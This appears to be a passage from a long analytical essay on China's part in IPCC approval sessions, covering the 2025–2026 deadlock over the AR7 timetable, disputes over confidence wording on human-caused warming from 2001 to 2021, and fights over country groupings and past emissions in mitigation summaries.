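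Both accounts could be right, because most of the last day's bargaining took place in a huddle that lasted through the afternoon and into the evening, and the Bulletin does not attribute what delegates say in huddles. Someone counting only plenary interventions would conclude that China played a minor part in the dispute, although reporters described it as a leading participant.

The huddle produced one new option, which Italy and Ireland explained to the plenary. It allowed one extra month for the mitigation report, and perhaps a second if the authors could start earlier. India restated its earlier proposal, which Saudi Arabia and South Africa supported. It scheduled the physical science report for July 2028, the impacts report for December 2028 and the mitigation report for April 2029. Tejal Kanitkar, a member of the Indian delegation, called this a "considerable display of flexibility",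 because the stocktake would still get the physical science report. The stocktake would not get the other two reports, which cover adaptation, damage and emission cuts.

Late on Saturday night, more than 30 hours after the session was due to end, governments accepted an interim deal. They approved the three outlines, opened the call for authors and allowed the first author meetings to go ahead in 2025, but put off deciding the timetable. India and Saudi Arabia objected to a request that these meetings start "as soon as possible", and governments removed the phrase. Bart van den Hurk, a co-chair of Working Group II, said scientists would now be volunteering without knowing for how long.

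### Why the resisting states wanted more time

Critics thought the aim was to miss the stocktake. Portfolio says China, India and Saudi Arabia probably feared that the new findings would increase the pressure on them to cut emissions. Dawn's *Nations fail to break deadlock on UN climate report timing* quotes Zhe Yao of Greenpeace East Asia as saying that the deadlock "only serves those who wish to hold back climate action". Skea disagreed, telling Keating and colleagues that the opposition was about the time countries needed to review drafts and had nothing to do with the political calendar.

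The concern about participation is real. Kenya shared it, and Joyce Kimutai, the climate scientist who represents Kenya at the IPCC, defended it again in *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026). Some scientists in poorer countries struggle to publish in time for the IPCC to include their work, or to get leave from their jobs for unpaid authorship.

But the countries with the least capacity mostly wanted the faster timetable. Many least developed countries and small island states rely on IPCC reports because they produce little research themselves. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin describes their deep frustration that the Hangzhou meeting had not produced a timetable to serve the stocktake. Luxembourg also disputed that the schedule was unusually tight, comparing it with the fifth assessment because the pandemic had delayed the sixth. Both points weaken the participation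 argument as a reason to miss 2028, although they do not show that the governments that made it were insincere. China's motives are especially uncertain because little of what it said about the timetable is on record.

### Lima, Bangkok and Addis Ababa

Governments tried again in Lima in October 2025. They considered a compromise with longer timelines, but positions on both sides "remained entrenched", according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *63rd Session of the IPCC (IPCC-63)* (2025).

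The provisional agenda for the next session, in Bangkok in March 2026, left out the timetable. Algeria, China, Egypt, Kenya, India and others objected, and governments added it on the first day, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC frustrating and disappointing meeting leaves AR7 timeline in deadlock*. The Bangkok session also ended without a timetable. China's objection fits poorly with the view that it only wanted to stall, since a government that benefits from having no decision has little reason to demand a debate. China may have worried that the scientists would work towards 2028 anyway if nobody raised the matter.

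Many saw the session in Addis Ababa, from 12 to 16 October 2026, as the last chance to fix dates before COP33. Ministers from 35 countries, most of them European or small island states, published a letter beforehand criticising "those whose entrenched interests are at odds with reducing greenhouse gases". ETV Bharat's *IPCC Urges End To Deadlock Over Climate Science Reports* (2026), an AFP story, named Saudi Arabia, China and India among the states pushing for 2029. It added that China was reportedly considering a bid to host COP33 after India withdrew its offer, which could make China the host of the stocktake whose evidence was in dispute.

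China was less visible once the session began. It is not on the Bulletin's list of states that supported 2029 for the impacts and mitigation reports, which Asianet Newsable's *Deadlock Over Climate Science Schedule Raises Fresh Questions* gives as Saudi Arabia, India, Russia, Iran, Iraq, Algeria, Syria and Belarus. India and Saudi Arabia argued for delay most actively, according to UA.News' *IPCC scientists will continue work on reports despite deadlock*. China may have softened its position, or it may have let others speak for it, as it could in Hangzhou.

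A contact group reduced seven options to four. Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, gives the dates, which are set out here next to India's proposal from Hangzhou:

| Proposal | Physical science | Impacts | Mitigation | Reports out before COP33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India, 2025 | July 2028 | December 2028 | April 2029 | 1 |
| Option 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 | 3 |
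| Option 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 | 2 |
| Option 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 | 1 |
| Option 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 | 3 |

All four options deliver the physical science report by May 2028, so that report was no longer preventing agreement. The remaining disagreement was about the reports on impacts and on cutting emissions, which bear most directly on what governments should do and pay for. This fits the critics' reading, but it also fits the workload argument, because spacing out the reports gives reviewers more time with each.

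Even the fast options would be late for part of the stocktake. Bomzan, who writes for the Third World Network, an advocacy group that favours the slower schedule, notes that its technical phase ends in June 2028. Under options 1 and 4, the impacts and mitigation reports would miss that phase and reach governments in time only for the political decisions at COP33.

Zambia argued that the IPCC could meet the 2028 date and still protect participation by avoiding overlapping reviews and giving developing countries more support. Governments also discussed paying for two delegates from each developing country instead of one, which the secretariat thought could raise the cost of finishing the assessment by up to a quarter. They adopted neither a timetable nor a budget. Skea suspended the session after some delegates from poorer countries had left to catch their flights. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026)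 notes that it was the sixth failure in a row.

Work has continued without a timetable because the Hangzhou deal allowed it to begin without one. By October 2026, the groups on physical science and impacts were preparing their first drafts for review. Nearly 120 of the 664 authors signed an open letter promising to carry on promptly and warning that an assessment published after the decisions it is meant to inform cannot serve its purpose. On 26 October the secretariat asked delegates to keep 1 to 3 December free for an online session on the timetable and the budget, the two items left over from Addis Ababa.

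## Disputes over confidence levels and human causation

Since 2001, each IPCC summary on the physical science of climate change has stated the human role in recent warming more firmly than the last. The 2001 summary called it likely that greenhouse gases had caused most of the warming, and the 2007 summary called it very likely. The 2013 summary called it extremely likely that human influence was the dominant cause, and the 2021 summary stated human influence as a fact. China disputed the first two findings directly, but its recorded objections to the later ones were narrower or absent.

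### Shanghai, 2001

Delegates from about 100 governments met in Shanghai in January 2001 to approve the physical science summary. The most contentious subject was the cause of the previous 50 years of warming. Simulations at the Hadley Centre, a British climate research institute, had provided important new evidence on this question. According to the IPCC's *Climate Change 2001*, the governments approved the summary unanimously after going through it line by line.

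China had nevertheless objected to the finding that human greenhouse gas emissions were warming the climate, according to *The Chinese position* (2001), a report in the Indian environmental magazine Down To Earth. Chinese representatives accused the IPCC of ignoring scientists who thought the warming was part of a normal fluctuation. Lu Xuedu, a delegate from the Ministry of Science and Technology, said the IPCC tended to "fix the conclusion first" and then look for evidence. The report does not record what wording China wanted or whether other states supported it. The Shanghai session is therefore good evidence that China disputed the finding, but weak evidence of how it tried to change the text.

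The criticism is striking because Ding Yihui, one of the two scientists in charge of the report, was Chinese. He had become the first director of China's National Climate Center in 1994, according to *Shaping China's Climate Community* (2023). Lu came from a different part of the government and evidently did not feel bound by Ding's work.

The IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* (2001) defined "likely" as a 66–90% chance and "very likely" as a 90–99% chance. Unlike the ranges in later reports, these did not overlap, so if a delegation wanted to weaken "very likely" to "likely", authors who considered the finding very likely could reject the change as false.

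### "Very likely" in Paris, 2007

Governments considered the next physical science summary in Paris from 29 January to 1 February 2007. Susan Solomon, an American atmospheric chemist, and Qin Dahe of China co-chaired the session. According to the draft, the increase in greenhouse gases from human activities had very likely caused most of the observed rise in global temperature.

The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *10th Session of the IPCC Working Group I (WGI)* (2007) records that China and Saudi Arabia wanted to qualify "very likely" and suggested "likely" or "increasingly" very likely. The second phrase is not on the IPCC's scale, and it is unclear what probability it would have conveyed to readers.

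Fourteen named governments opposed them, including the United States, Japan, Argentina, Kenya and many European states, as did the authors. The United States urged delegates not to redo the underlying assessment, and Belgium reminded them that the document was a summary "for" policymakers and not "by" them. Solomon and Australia then pointed out that the rules allowed a footnote to record one country's disagreement.

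Colombia suggested a different footnote that would repeat the definition of "very likely". China asked for a reference to the uncertainty of climate models. The delegates settled on a footnote stating that "consideration of remaining uncertainty is based on current methodologies", and "very likely" stayed in the text.

The footnote on remaining uncertainty therefore settled this dispute, but it gave China and Saudi Arabia very little. Every finding in the summary rests on current methods, so the footnote adds no particular doubt about the cause of warming. It does not mention models or name any country. China got the word "uncertainty" placed next to the central finding, and the authors kept their probability.

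The two countries also had concerns about the box that introduced this part of the summary, so Solomon moved a sentence quoting the 2001 conclusion on greenhouse gases from the box to the text below. Anyone who read only the box could no longer see how much the finding had strengthened in six years. This too was a small loss, since the comparison still appeared a few lines later.

### The comparison with the sun

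China and Saudi Arabia had more success with a sentence about *radiative forcing*, which is a change in the balance between the energy the Earth receives and the energy it loses, measured in watts per square metre. A positive forcing warms the planet. The draft said in bold type that the forcing from human activities was likely to have been at least five times greater than that from changes in the sun.

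Britain, France, Germany, New Zealand and others wanted to keep the comparison. China and Saudi Arabia wanted to delete it, arguing that the levels of confidence in the two quantities could not be compared. The United States and others replied that measurements of the sun had been extremely good since satellites began making them.

Japan asked why the authors had not written "ten times". The best estimates were 1.6 watts per square metre for human activities and 0.12 for the sun, a ratio of about 13 to 1. The authors explained that they had chosen "five times" because of the error bars.

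China and Saudi Arabia had some basis for their objection. The estimates cover the period since 1750, but satellites have observed the sun only since the 1970s, so the American reply dealt with only part of the problem. However, the authors had already made a large allowance for it by cutting the ratio from 13 to "at least five" and adding "likely". Anyone with remaining scientific doubts could have asked for a lower number, such as three, but the Bulletin does not record that either country did so.

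A contact group co-chaired by Egypt and France failed to agree. The dispute went back to Solomon, who late on the last night proposed deleting the comparison, and the delegates accepted.

The summary still had a chart showing the human and solar forcings, so a careful reader could work out the ratio, but other readers lost a short answer to the popular claim that the sun had caused the warming. The states on each side were much the same as in the dispute over "very likely", but this time refusing to agree was enough to keep the comparison out. Governments could publish a summary without it, whereas it would have been very hard to publish one that did not say how likely it was that people had caused the warming.

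### Where the authors agreed with China

In other Paris disputes, the authors sided with China. Germany and Canada wanted a new sentence saying that the warming trend had increased over the previous 25 years. China objected because the climate also varies naturally from decade to decade. Canada, Germany and Switzerland later tried to add an accelerating trend to the statement that warming was "unequivocal". China, New Zealand and South Africa objected for the same reason, and the trend stayed out of that part of the summary.

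The caution looks wise in hindsight. The Earth's surface warmed more slowly between 1998 and 2012, and delegates at the next approval session spent much of the week working out how to explain this. A claim in the 2007 summary that warming was accelerating would have made this harder.

China also asked for smaller qualifications in Paris, with varying success:

- It wanted the introduction to mention outstanding uncertainties. Delegates did not agree, and they also left out suggestions from South Africa and Argentina about the coverage of climate data.
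- It pointed out that scientists did not sufficiently understand the indirect effects of *aerosols*, which are fine particles that mostly cool the climate. The delegates limited a claim of better understanding to "some aspects" of aerosols.
- It thought a sentence on the faster growth of carbon dioxide could mislead, because the measurements vary so much. A contact group added a reference to year-to-year variability.
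- It asked to delete sentences on how changes in the carbon cycle would affect the emission cuts needed, since these relied on only three models. The authors replied that the three were representative of a larger study with eleven. The sentences stayed, in less emphatic language.

The introduction was probably the weakest place to ask for a reference to uncertainty, since a general reminder that uncertainties exist would have applied to everything in the summary. Delegates accepted China's points about aerosols and carbon dioxide because each was about a particular quantity, and they could check it against the report.

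China also gave way on the last open sentence of the session. The sentence compared future temperatures in Greenland with those of about 125,000 years ago, when sea level was 4 to 6 metres higher. China worried that policymakers would expect a similar rise within a century, but late on Thursday night it accepted the proposed text, saying it was willing to finish the approval.

### Brussels, 2007

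Two months later, Working Group II took its summary on climate change impacts to governments in Brussels. A bold heading in the draft stated with "very high confidence" that regional climate change was affecting many natural systems on all continents and in some oceans. China, supported by Saudi Arabia, asked for "high confidence" instead. France, Austria, Belgium, Britain, the United States, Germany, Canada and others wanted to keep the authors' rating, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *8th Session of IPCC Working Group II (WGII)* (2007).

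Britain suggested calling the impacts "very likely", which at the time meant almost the same probability as "very high confidence". China opposed this as well, so its objection was to the level of certainty rather than the wording.

The authors explained that they had several independent lines of evidence, each of which deserved high confidence alone, and that together these deserved more because they all pointed the same way. A simple calculation shows why this is reasonable. Suppose someone initially thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false. One line of evidence then raises the probability to 80%, which is what "high confidence" meant at the time. That is odds of 4 to 1. A second independent line of the same strength multiplies the odds by four again, to 16 to 1, or about 94%.

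The calculation works only if the lines of evidence are independent. If the studies share the same faulty data or come from the same few places, a second line adds less. The delegates knew the coverage was uneven, and the final summary mentions a "marked scarcity" of data from developing countries. China could have made a serious argument from this, but the objection the Bulletin records is that scientists in China's own delegation disagreed with the rating.

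The dispute returned to the plenary early on Friday, after the session should have ended. The authors said that if governments removed "very", they wanted a footnote stating that they disagreed and still had very high confidence. They said it was unprecedented in the IPCC for a government to question sound, widely used methods and then the authors' work, and they asked for a formal protest to be recorded.

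Towards the end of the meeting, the United States suggested deleting the confidence level and keeping the rest of the sentence. Japan proposed adding a footnote with the authors' view, and the authors strongly supported this proposal. The governments deleted the confidence level and did not add the footnote.

Accounts of what China wanted differ. *UN experts near deal on climate warning* (2007), a Reuters story in the Mail & Guardian, says that China wanted no mention of the confidence level. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin says that China asked for a lower level and that the United States proposed deleting the label. Reuters was writing on Friday morning, before the talks ended, and China may have changed its request overnight. A photograph in the Bulletin's *8th Session, IPCC working Group II Meeting* (2007) shows delegates from China, the United States, Saudi Arabia and the EU conferring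 early that morning. They may have worked out the deletion together before the United States proposed it in plenary.

The heading in the final text has no confidence level, so the governments dropped the label rather than lowering it. Accounts in which China got "very high" reduced to "high" are wrong about this sentence. Some accounts also say an author walked out. Neither the Bulletin nor Reuters mentions this, and the Bulletin describes the authors still arguing for their footnote when the plenary last discussed the sentence. One author may have left while the others stayed, but the formal protest is much better documented.

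The final sentence is also broader than the draft, citing evidence from "most" oceans rather than "some". Without the confidence label, readers no longer had the authors' own estimate of how sure they were. A reader who did not know about the dispute might even take the unlabelled sentence as more certain than a labelled one.

The protest was only a partial success for the authors. They avoided putting their names to a rating they thought was wrong, but the author check could not protect the label once deletion became an option. The footnote rule that Solomon had used in Paris did not help, because it was for countries that disagreed with the text, and in Brussels the authors were the ones who disagreed.

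In both cities, Saudi Arabia was the only country recorded as supporting China, and the authors firmly opposed China's position. Three differences probably help explain why "very" survived in Paris but not in Brussels. The Brussels heading still made sense without a rating. The United States had defended the authors' rating but then proposed a solution that did not require China to concede. The Brussels session also ran very late, with delegates starting the last two of the summary's five sections after 10 pm on Thursday and working through the night before a press conference the next morning.

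The United States also took advantage of the limited time during the same session. Supported by Saudi Arabia, it asked to remove a whole passage listing the systems and regions that climate change would affect most. It said it had no problem with the substance, but other sections already covered it and there was too little time for discussion. The passage was removed, although nine other governments were named as opposing the deletion and France complained about removing text at the request of one or two delegations.

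### When lower confidence was justified

Some of the requests made in Brussels for lower confidence ratings had better grounds. A paragraph on marine and freshwater life began with "very high confidence", but two of its three examples had only "high confidence". China asked what the higher rating was based on. Australia advised erring on the conservative side, and the delegates agreed to "high confidence". The inconsistency was plain from the draft, so the authors did not need to defend a method.

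China also said that warming of more than 3°C would not reduce crop yields everywhere, and after consulting the authors, the delegates changed the text to say that yields would fall in some regions. Another query led to a less useful change. China questioned a statement that "more than 90%" of 29,000 sets of observations were consistent with warming, and after the authors explained their data again, the delegates settled on "more than 89%".

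The best example of a useful objection came from India. The draft said that Himalayan glaciers would disappear, and India asked for "recede". The United States noticed an apparent inconsistency about the date in the underlying chapter. The delegates adopted "recede" and dropped the confidence level. The chapter's claim about the glaciers turned out to be a serious error, which the IPCC corrected in 2010. The objection had kept that error out of the summary. Governments can therefore find mistakes that authors and reviewers have missed, even if they are looking because a finding is inconvenient.

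### Stockholm, 2013

Official doubts persisted in China after it approved the 2007 summary. In January 2010, Xie Zhenhua, its lead climate negotiator, called warming a "solid fact" but questioned whether human emissions were causing it, citing disputes among scientists, according to Physics Today's *China's change on climate change* (2010). His comments followed the publication of hacked emails between climate researchers and the correction about the glaciers. The glacier error concerned an impact of warming and had no bearing on its cause.

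By the time governments met in Stockholm in September 2013, the authors had raised the probability that human influence was the main cause to "extremely likely", which means at least 95%. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *12th Session of IPCC Working Group I (WGI)* (2013) records no Chinese objection to this rating. Britain wanted to add a sentence saying that evidence for the human role had grown since the previous report. Only Saudi Arabia is on record as opposing the sentence, which was included. In its analysis of the session, the Bulletin singles out Saudi Arabia for "tirelessly stressing uncertainties" and does not criticize China for this.

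China spoke mostly about how to present particular numbers and relationships:

- It agreed with Japan that a passage on high sea levels more than 100,000 years ago should not link them causally to a particular temperature, because different mechanisms were at work before the industrial era. The final text kept a temperature but added that the Earth's orbit had been different.
- It wanted to describe the late 19th century by its dates, "1850-1900", and not as "pre-industrial". A contact group adopted text without the word.
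- With support from Saudi Arabia, it wanted to call warming and total carbon dioxide emissions "positively correlated", where the draft had them "approximately linear". Britain and Ireland supported the draft.

The last request would have removed useful information. A positive correlation means only that two things tend to rise together, whereas a roughly linear relationship means that each extra tonne of carbon dioxide adds about the same amount of warming, so a temperature limit implies a limit on total emissions. The wording had consequences for countries with growing emissions, as later disputes over emission figures showed.

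Delegates also argued about the recent slowdown in surface warming. For a passage on the differences between short-term observations and model simulations, most states that spoke wanted to refer to periods of 10 to 15 years in general. China wanted to mention only the past 15 years, but accepted a compromise that gave 1998–2012 as an example.

This is somewhat inconsistent with China's position in Paris, where it had argued that natural variation made even a 25-year trend unreliable. The Bulletin does not give China's reasons. China may have wanted to draw attention to the slowdown, to limit criticism of the models to the one period everyone was discussing, or both.

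### "Unequivocally" in 2021

Because of the pandemic, governments approved the next physical science summary online, over two weeks in July and August 2021. In its opening statement, China said the draft overestimated the rate of warming and asked for a clearer calculation of when warming would reach 1.5°C. It also wanted temperatures averaged over two or three decades instead of one.

A longer average is reasonable because it smooths out natural variation, and several other countries made a similar request. It also gives a lower figure when temperatures are rising, because the midpoint of a 20-year average is ten years in the past. At 0.2°C of warming per decade, a 20-year average is about 0.2°C below the present temperature, while a ten-year average is about 0.1°C below it. The authors replied that the IPCC had used ten-year averages before.

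The draft's first statement was that "human influence has warmed the climate system". Luxembourg wanted the stronger statement that "observed warming of the climate system is unequivocally caused by human influence". The Netherlands, France, Britain, Jamaica and others supported this, while Saudi Arabia, China and India opposed it, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *54th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-54)* (2021).

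The authors looked for wording in between and arrived at "human influence has unequivocally warmed the atmosphere, ocean, and land". Saudi Arabia objected to "unequivocally", and India thought the level of confidence differed between air, sea and land. Valérie Masson-Delmotte, the French co-chair, said the wording was a statement of fact, and the authors agreed. Saudi Arabia accepted the sentence after a small editorial change. The Bulletin does not name China among those who objected to the compromise.

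Luxembourg's sentence seems to say that people certainly caused all of the observed warming. The compromise says that people certainly caused warming but leaves the amount open. A careful scientist could therefore have accepted the compromise and objected to Luxembourg's sentence. Even so, the three objecting governments ended up with stronger text than the original draft. Two years later, they joined the other governments in approving a synthesis summary which says that human activities have "unequivocally caused global warming", much as Luxembourg had wanted.

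### Whether evidence or interests explain the change

China's objections to the finding that humans cause warming faded. It disputed the finding itself in 2001 and the probability assigned to it in 2007. There is no record of it objecting to the higher probability in 2013. In 2021 it opposed the strongest wording proposed, but there is no record of it objecting to the word "unequivocally" in the compromise. The simplest explanation is the growth in evidence over those 20 years.

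Another possibility is that China still had doubts but let Saudi Arabia express them. This probably explains some of China's silence, but it cannot explain the whole change, because Saudi Arabia was just as willing to object in 2007 and China spoke up anyway. China's priorities may also have shifted to parts of the reports that affected its own obligations more directly. It is not possible to tell from the session records whether this happened or China changed its mind about the science.

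Scientific caution, rather than obstruction, explains a fair number of China's requests. The authors agreed with China about the supposed acceleration, and in 2021 they confirmed its point that temperature does not rise linearly with greenhouse gas concentration. China's question about marine life revealed an inconsistent rating.

Caution explains the most important disputes less well. In the disputes over "very likely" and "very high confidence", the people who had assessed the evidence rejected China's view, and the record contains no specific scientific argument from China that they had overlooked. The records of the Paris, Brussels and Stockholm sessions also show no case of China asking for a higher confidence level or probability. A delegation that only wanted accurate ratings should occasionally have found one that was too low.

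In Brussels, China also opposed some text about policy. With Saudi Arabia, it wanted to delete a paragraph saying that adaptation alone would not be enough and that countries would need to cut emissions. The paragraph stayed but lost its sentence on cutting emissions. This objection is hard to explain as a worry about overconfidence, since few people would claim that adaptation could cope with unlimited warming. Most plausibly, China was concerned about both overconfidence and policy, and pressed hardest where a finding strengthened the case for cutting emissions.

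The main disputes from 2007 onwards were:

| Session and draft text | China's position | Others on its side | Authors' view | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris 2007: greenhouse gases "very likely" caused most warming | "Likely", or "increasingly" very likely | Saudi Arabia | Opposed | "Very likely" kept, with a footnote on uncertainty |
| Paris 2007: human forcing "at least five times" solar | Delete | Saudi Arabia | Defended the figure | Deleted |
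| Paris 2007: introduction | Mention outstanding uncertainties | None recorded | None recorded | Not added |
| Paris 2007: proposal to add an accelerating trend | Leave it out | New Zealand, South Africa | Agreed with China | Not added |
| Brussels 2007: "very high confidence" in observed impacts | "High confidence" | Saudi Arabia | Opposed, with a formal protest | No confidence level and no footnote |
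| Brussels 2007: "very high confidence" on marine and freshwater life | Questioned the basis | Australia | None recorded | "High confidence" |
| Stockholm 2013: models and observations over 10–15 years | Mention only the past 15 years | None recorded | None recorded | "1998–2012" added as an example |
| Online 2021: human influence "has warmed the climate system" | Opposed "unequivocally caused" | Saudi Arabia, India | Proposed a compromise | Human influence "has unequivocally warmed" air, sea and land |

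## Disputes over country groups, past emissions and targets

The IPCC's mitigation summaries cover where emissions come from, how they have grown and how quickly they would have to fall to limit warming. China contested text on these subjects in approval sessions in 2007, 2022 and 2023, and in written comments in 2014. Governments argue over the same subjects in the UN climate negotiations, where they decide who should cut emissions and who should pay for it.

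### Why these findings are harder to agree on

Under the 1992 UN climate convention, all countries share responsibility for the climate, but how much each should do depends on its contribution to the problem and its means. This principle is called *common but differentiated responsibilities*. The convention's Annex I lists the developed countries and the former communist economies of Europe. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol set emission limits only for countries on that list, which does not include China.

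A government can accept that people have warmed the planet and still argue that other countries should act first. It will find it harder to accept a sentence that those countries could quote in reply. Hughes gives the example of a box in the 2007 mitigation report that proposed how developed and developing countries might divide emissions cuts. Negotiators took the box to the Bali climate summit that December, and although they rejected its approach, it shaped their discussions. Governments could quote a comparison of countries' AI computing power just as easily.

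Such disputes began before China became active in the sessions. The mitigation report of the mid-1990s put a higher monetary value on a human life in developed countries than in developing ones. Developing countries could not accept this, and the IPCC had to hold an extra session to approve the summary.

The author check is also less useful here. Authors can reject a false figure for a country's emissions, but several true figures can point to different countries. The 2007 mitigation summary stated that Annex I countries had 20% of the world's population in 2004 and produced 46% of that year's greenhouse gas emissions. A government commenting on the 2014 draft put the developed countries' share of all emissions from 1850 to 2010 at 52%. The two sources may not define the developed countries in quite the same way, so combining them gives only a rough comparison:

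| Measure | Developed countries | Developing countries |
|---|---|---|
| Population, 2004 | 20% | 80% |
| Emissions in 2004 | 46% | 54% |
| Emissions from 1850 to 2010 | 52% | 48% |
| Emissions in 2004 per person (world average = 1) | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| Emissions from 1850 to 2010 per person alive in 2004 (world average = 1) | 2.6 | 0.6 |

Developing countries emitted more in 2004, but developed countries emitted over three times as much per person, or over four times as much counting all emissions since 1850. The government that supplied the 52% figure used it to argue that the draft was biased in saying developed countries bore much of the causal responsibility for climate change, but the same figure supports the draft when divided by population.

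### Bangkok, 2007

Governments met in Bangkok to approve the 2007 mitigation summary three weeks after the session on impacts in Brussels. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *9th Session of IPCC Working Group III (WGIII)* (2007) describes a constructive mood, with fewer political clashes than in Paris or Brussels. Text about obligations does not always meet harder resistance, then. Some delegates wanted to avoid another Brussels, and some of the people whom many considered disruptive had stayed away. (The Bulletin also confirms here that one author did leave the room in Brussels, to applause, after presenting her disagreement in writing.)

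The draft said that greenhouse gas emissions had grown by 70% since 1970. China, supported by Cuba, Brazil and Britain, also wanted figures from before 1970. The starting date matters because Europe and North America had industrialised long before then, while much of China's growth came later. China proposed using a 2006 report by the Oak Ridge National Laboratory, an American research centre. The United States, Canada and the IPCC's chair replied that the summary could not include information missing from the underlying report. The delegates instead adopted wording from South Africa on how greenhouse gas concentrations had risen since pre-industrial times.

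Past emissions came up again after midnight on the last night. Brazil, which had missed the contact group, wanted the heading on long-term emission cuts to mention "past emissions". Many delegations opposed this, having spent hours on the text. China acknowledged their work but sympathised with Brazil, as did Argentina and India. More talks began at about 3.30 am. Australia suggested a footnote, and the delegates adopted China's wording for it, "historical GHG emissions since pre-industrial times", and left the heading unchanged.

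China also raised objections about *stabilisation levels*, the concentrations at which greenhouse gases in the air would stop rising. Lower levels require deeper and earlier emission cuts. The draft said that cutting emissions would reduce global GDP by at most 3% by 2030 and might increase it slightly, and it rated the support for this as "much evidence". China argued that the rating was too high for the strictest range, 445 to 535 parts per million. Seven governments opposed China, including the United States and Germany. The authors said the 3% came from 11 studies and was the highest estimate, but after informal talks the rating fell to "medium".

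China had a reasonable case. When Australia asked about a table of the same costs, the authors said that the literature on the strictest range was enough to give a spread of costs but not a median. The lower rating also suited any government that did not want to be told that strict limits would be cheap. The session record does not show how much each of these reasons mattered to China.

China had less success in keeping temperatures out of the long-term section. It questioned whether Working Group III had a mandate to define a critical climate threshold, and pointed out that the outline for the report did not mention temperature. The authors replied that showing the associated warming would make concentrations easier for policymakers to understand. The final summary has a figure showing the relationship between concentrations and warming.

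In Brussels, China and Saudi Arabia had strongly opposed tables linking the effects of climate change to greenhouse gas concentrations and dates, and the final impacts summary omitted them. Both disputes concerned information that helps readers choose a target. Once a summary lists the damage expected at each concentration, a government that wants a high limit has to defend accepting the damage expected at that limit.

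Some of the deletions in Bangkok concerned where emission cuts would take place. China and India succeeded in removing a statement that more than half of the potential cuts from buildings were in developing countries, and the delegates dropped a similar statement about industry. The draft also said that international agreements covering a smaller share of global emissions would cost the world more, which implied that large developing countries should join them. China suggested "wider participation" instead, and Brazil objected that even this was policy advice. The delegates agreed to say that "greater cooperative efforts" would reduce costs, without specifying who should cooperate.

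Developed countries had their own sensitivities. The United States wanted to remove a reference to the risk that nuclear power could contribute to the spread of weapons, and Germany opposed this. Nuclear power was the most difficult issue of the week, according to the Bulletin, and it divided the European Union. Austria still disagreed with the final text on nuclear power, so the delegates approved it and recorded Austria's objection in a footnote. Another footnote recorded Tuvalu's disagreement with a passage on forests, so the prospect of being named evidently does not deter every government from objecting.

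### China's written comments on the 2014 summary

Governments considered the next mitigation summary in Berlin in April 2014, while they were negotiating what became the 2015 Paris Agreement. They had to decide whether that agreement would keep the division between developed and developing countries, so both groups had reason to care how the IPCC described the division.

In its written comments, China complained that the draft dealt with recent annual emissions and neglected cumulative emissions. It called the period from 2000 to 2010 "highly sensitive to its starting and ending years". It also objected that the draft gave cumulative carbon dioxide emissions "without considering the population factor". China asked for several measures side by side, including annual and cumulative emissions, totals and per-person amounts, and in particular "historical per capita accumulative emissions".

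The point about dates is sound, because China's emissions grew exceptionally fast in that decade and starting in 2000 makes its contribution to the growth look especially large. But recent emissions also show where policy could make a difference now. China did not ask the authors to remove them, and a summary with all the measures China listed would have been more informative than the draft.

China asked for figures by five world regions, one of which combined it with India and other developing countries in Asia. This grouping was not neutral either, because India's emissions per person were much lower and the regional average would have made China's own emissions less visible.

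The IPCC removed most governments' names from the published comments, but Hughes could still distinguish the positions of developed and developing countries. Both sides wanted the summary to include facts that helped their case. In several comments, developed countries asked for more on current and future emissions. One complained that the draft had left out a headline finding from the report's energy chapter, that coal use in Asia had substantially driven the rise in global emissions. One developing country asked to delete a phrase about the rapid growth of emissions outside Annex I.

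### What income groups would have shown

The 2014 draft grouped countries as low, lower-middle, upper-middle or high income. Grouping countries this way gives different results from dividing them by Annex I membership, because the countries outside Annex I range from some of the world's poorest to rich ones such as Singapore and Saudi Arabia. China was an upper-middle-income country by then.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a billion people in rich countries emit 12 tonnes each per year, a billion in upper-middle-income countries emit 7 tonnes each, and three billion in poorer countries emit 1.5 tonnes each. A table that combines the last two groups gives them an average of about 2.9 tonnes, so the rich emit about four times as much per person as everyone else. A table with all three groups shows that upper-middle-income countries emit over half as much per person as the rich and nearly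 five times as much as the poor. Both tables are accurate, but only the second suggests that upper-middle-income countries should also make cuts.

Governments had been arguing about these categories since they agreed the report's outline. According to Hughes, many developed countries wanted the report to assess how countries should be grouped, while the larger emitters among developing countries resisted any chapter heading or bullet point that would allow it. By the Berlin session, Navroz Dubash, Marc Fleurbaey and Sivan Kartha, who all helped write the mitigation report, considered the grouping of countries "perhaps the single most contentious issue" in the climate negotiations.

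The chair sent the dispute in Berlin to a contact group, which met over three days without reaching agreement. Governments then deleted four figures, by Hughes's count, and all the accompanying paragraphs. They also removed the references readers would have used to find the material in the full report. The countries that opposed the income groups said they worried negotiators would use the summary in talks on the new agreement.

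Hughes does not name those countries. China had a clear interest in avoiding an upper-middle-income category, but in the written comment Hughes quotes, it asked for additional measures and did not ask for the income groups to be removed. The evidence is too weak to say that China led the deletion.

### Suppression or a fair objection

Some of the report's authors saw the deletions in Berlin as political suppression. Robert Stavins, an American economist whose text on international cooperation was heavily cut at the same session, complained in a letter to the IPCC's Bureau, which he then published on his blog with the deleted text. The deleted figures appeared in the journal *Science*, where David Victor, Reyer Gerlagh and Giovanni Baiocchi criticised their removal. The opposing governments' explanation supports this reading, since they objected to how people might use the figures, not to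 their accuracy.

Dubash, Fleurbaey and Kartha took a different view, also in *Science*. They considered the objection to the income groups fair, because the choice of categories depends on values as well as data. Grouping countries by present income draws attention to who can afford to act now, and grouping them by Annex I to who industrialised first. Evidence about emissions cannot show which of these matters more. One comment on the draft suggested comparing rich and poor people, or multinational companies, instead of countries.

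In a third article, Ottmar Edenhofer, who had co-chaired the mitigation report, and his colleague Jan Minx compared scientists to mapmakers and policymakers to navigators. They argued that scientists should set out the possible routes and where they lead, and governments should choose between them. This comparison is helpful for thinking about options for cutting emissions. It works less well for country groups, because scientists have to decide which countries to group together, and the governments in Berlin were arguing about that decision.

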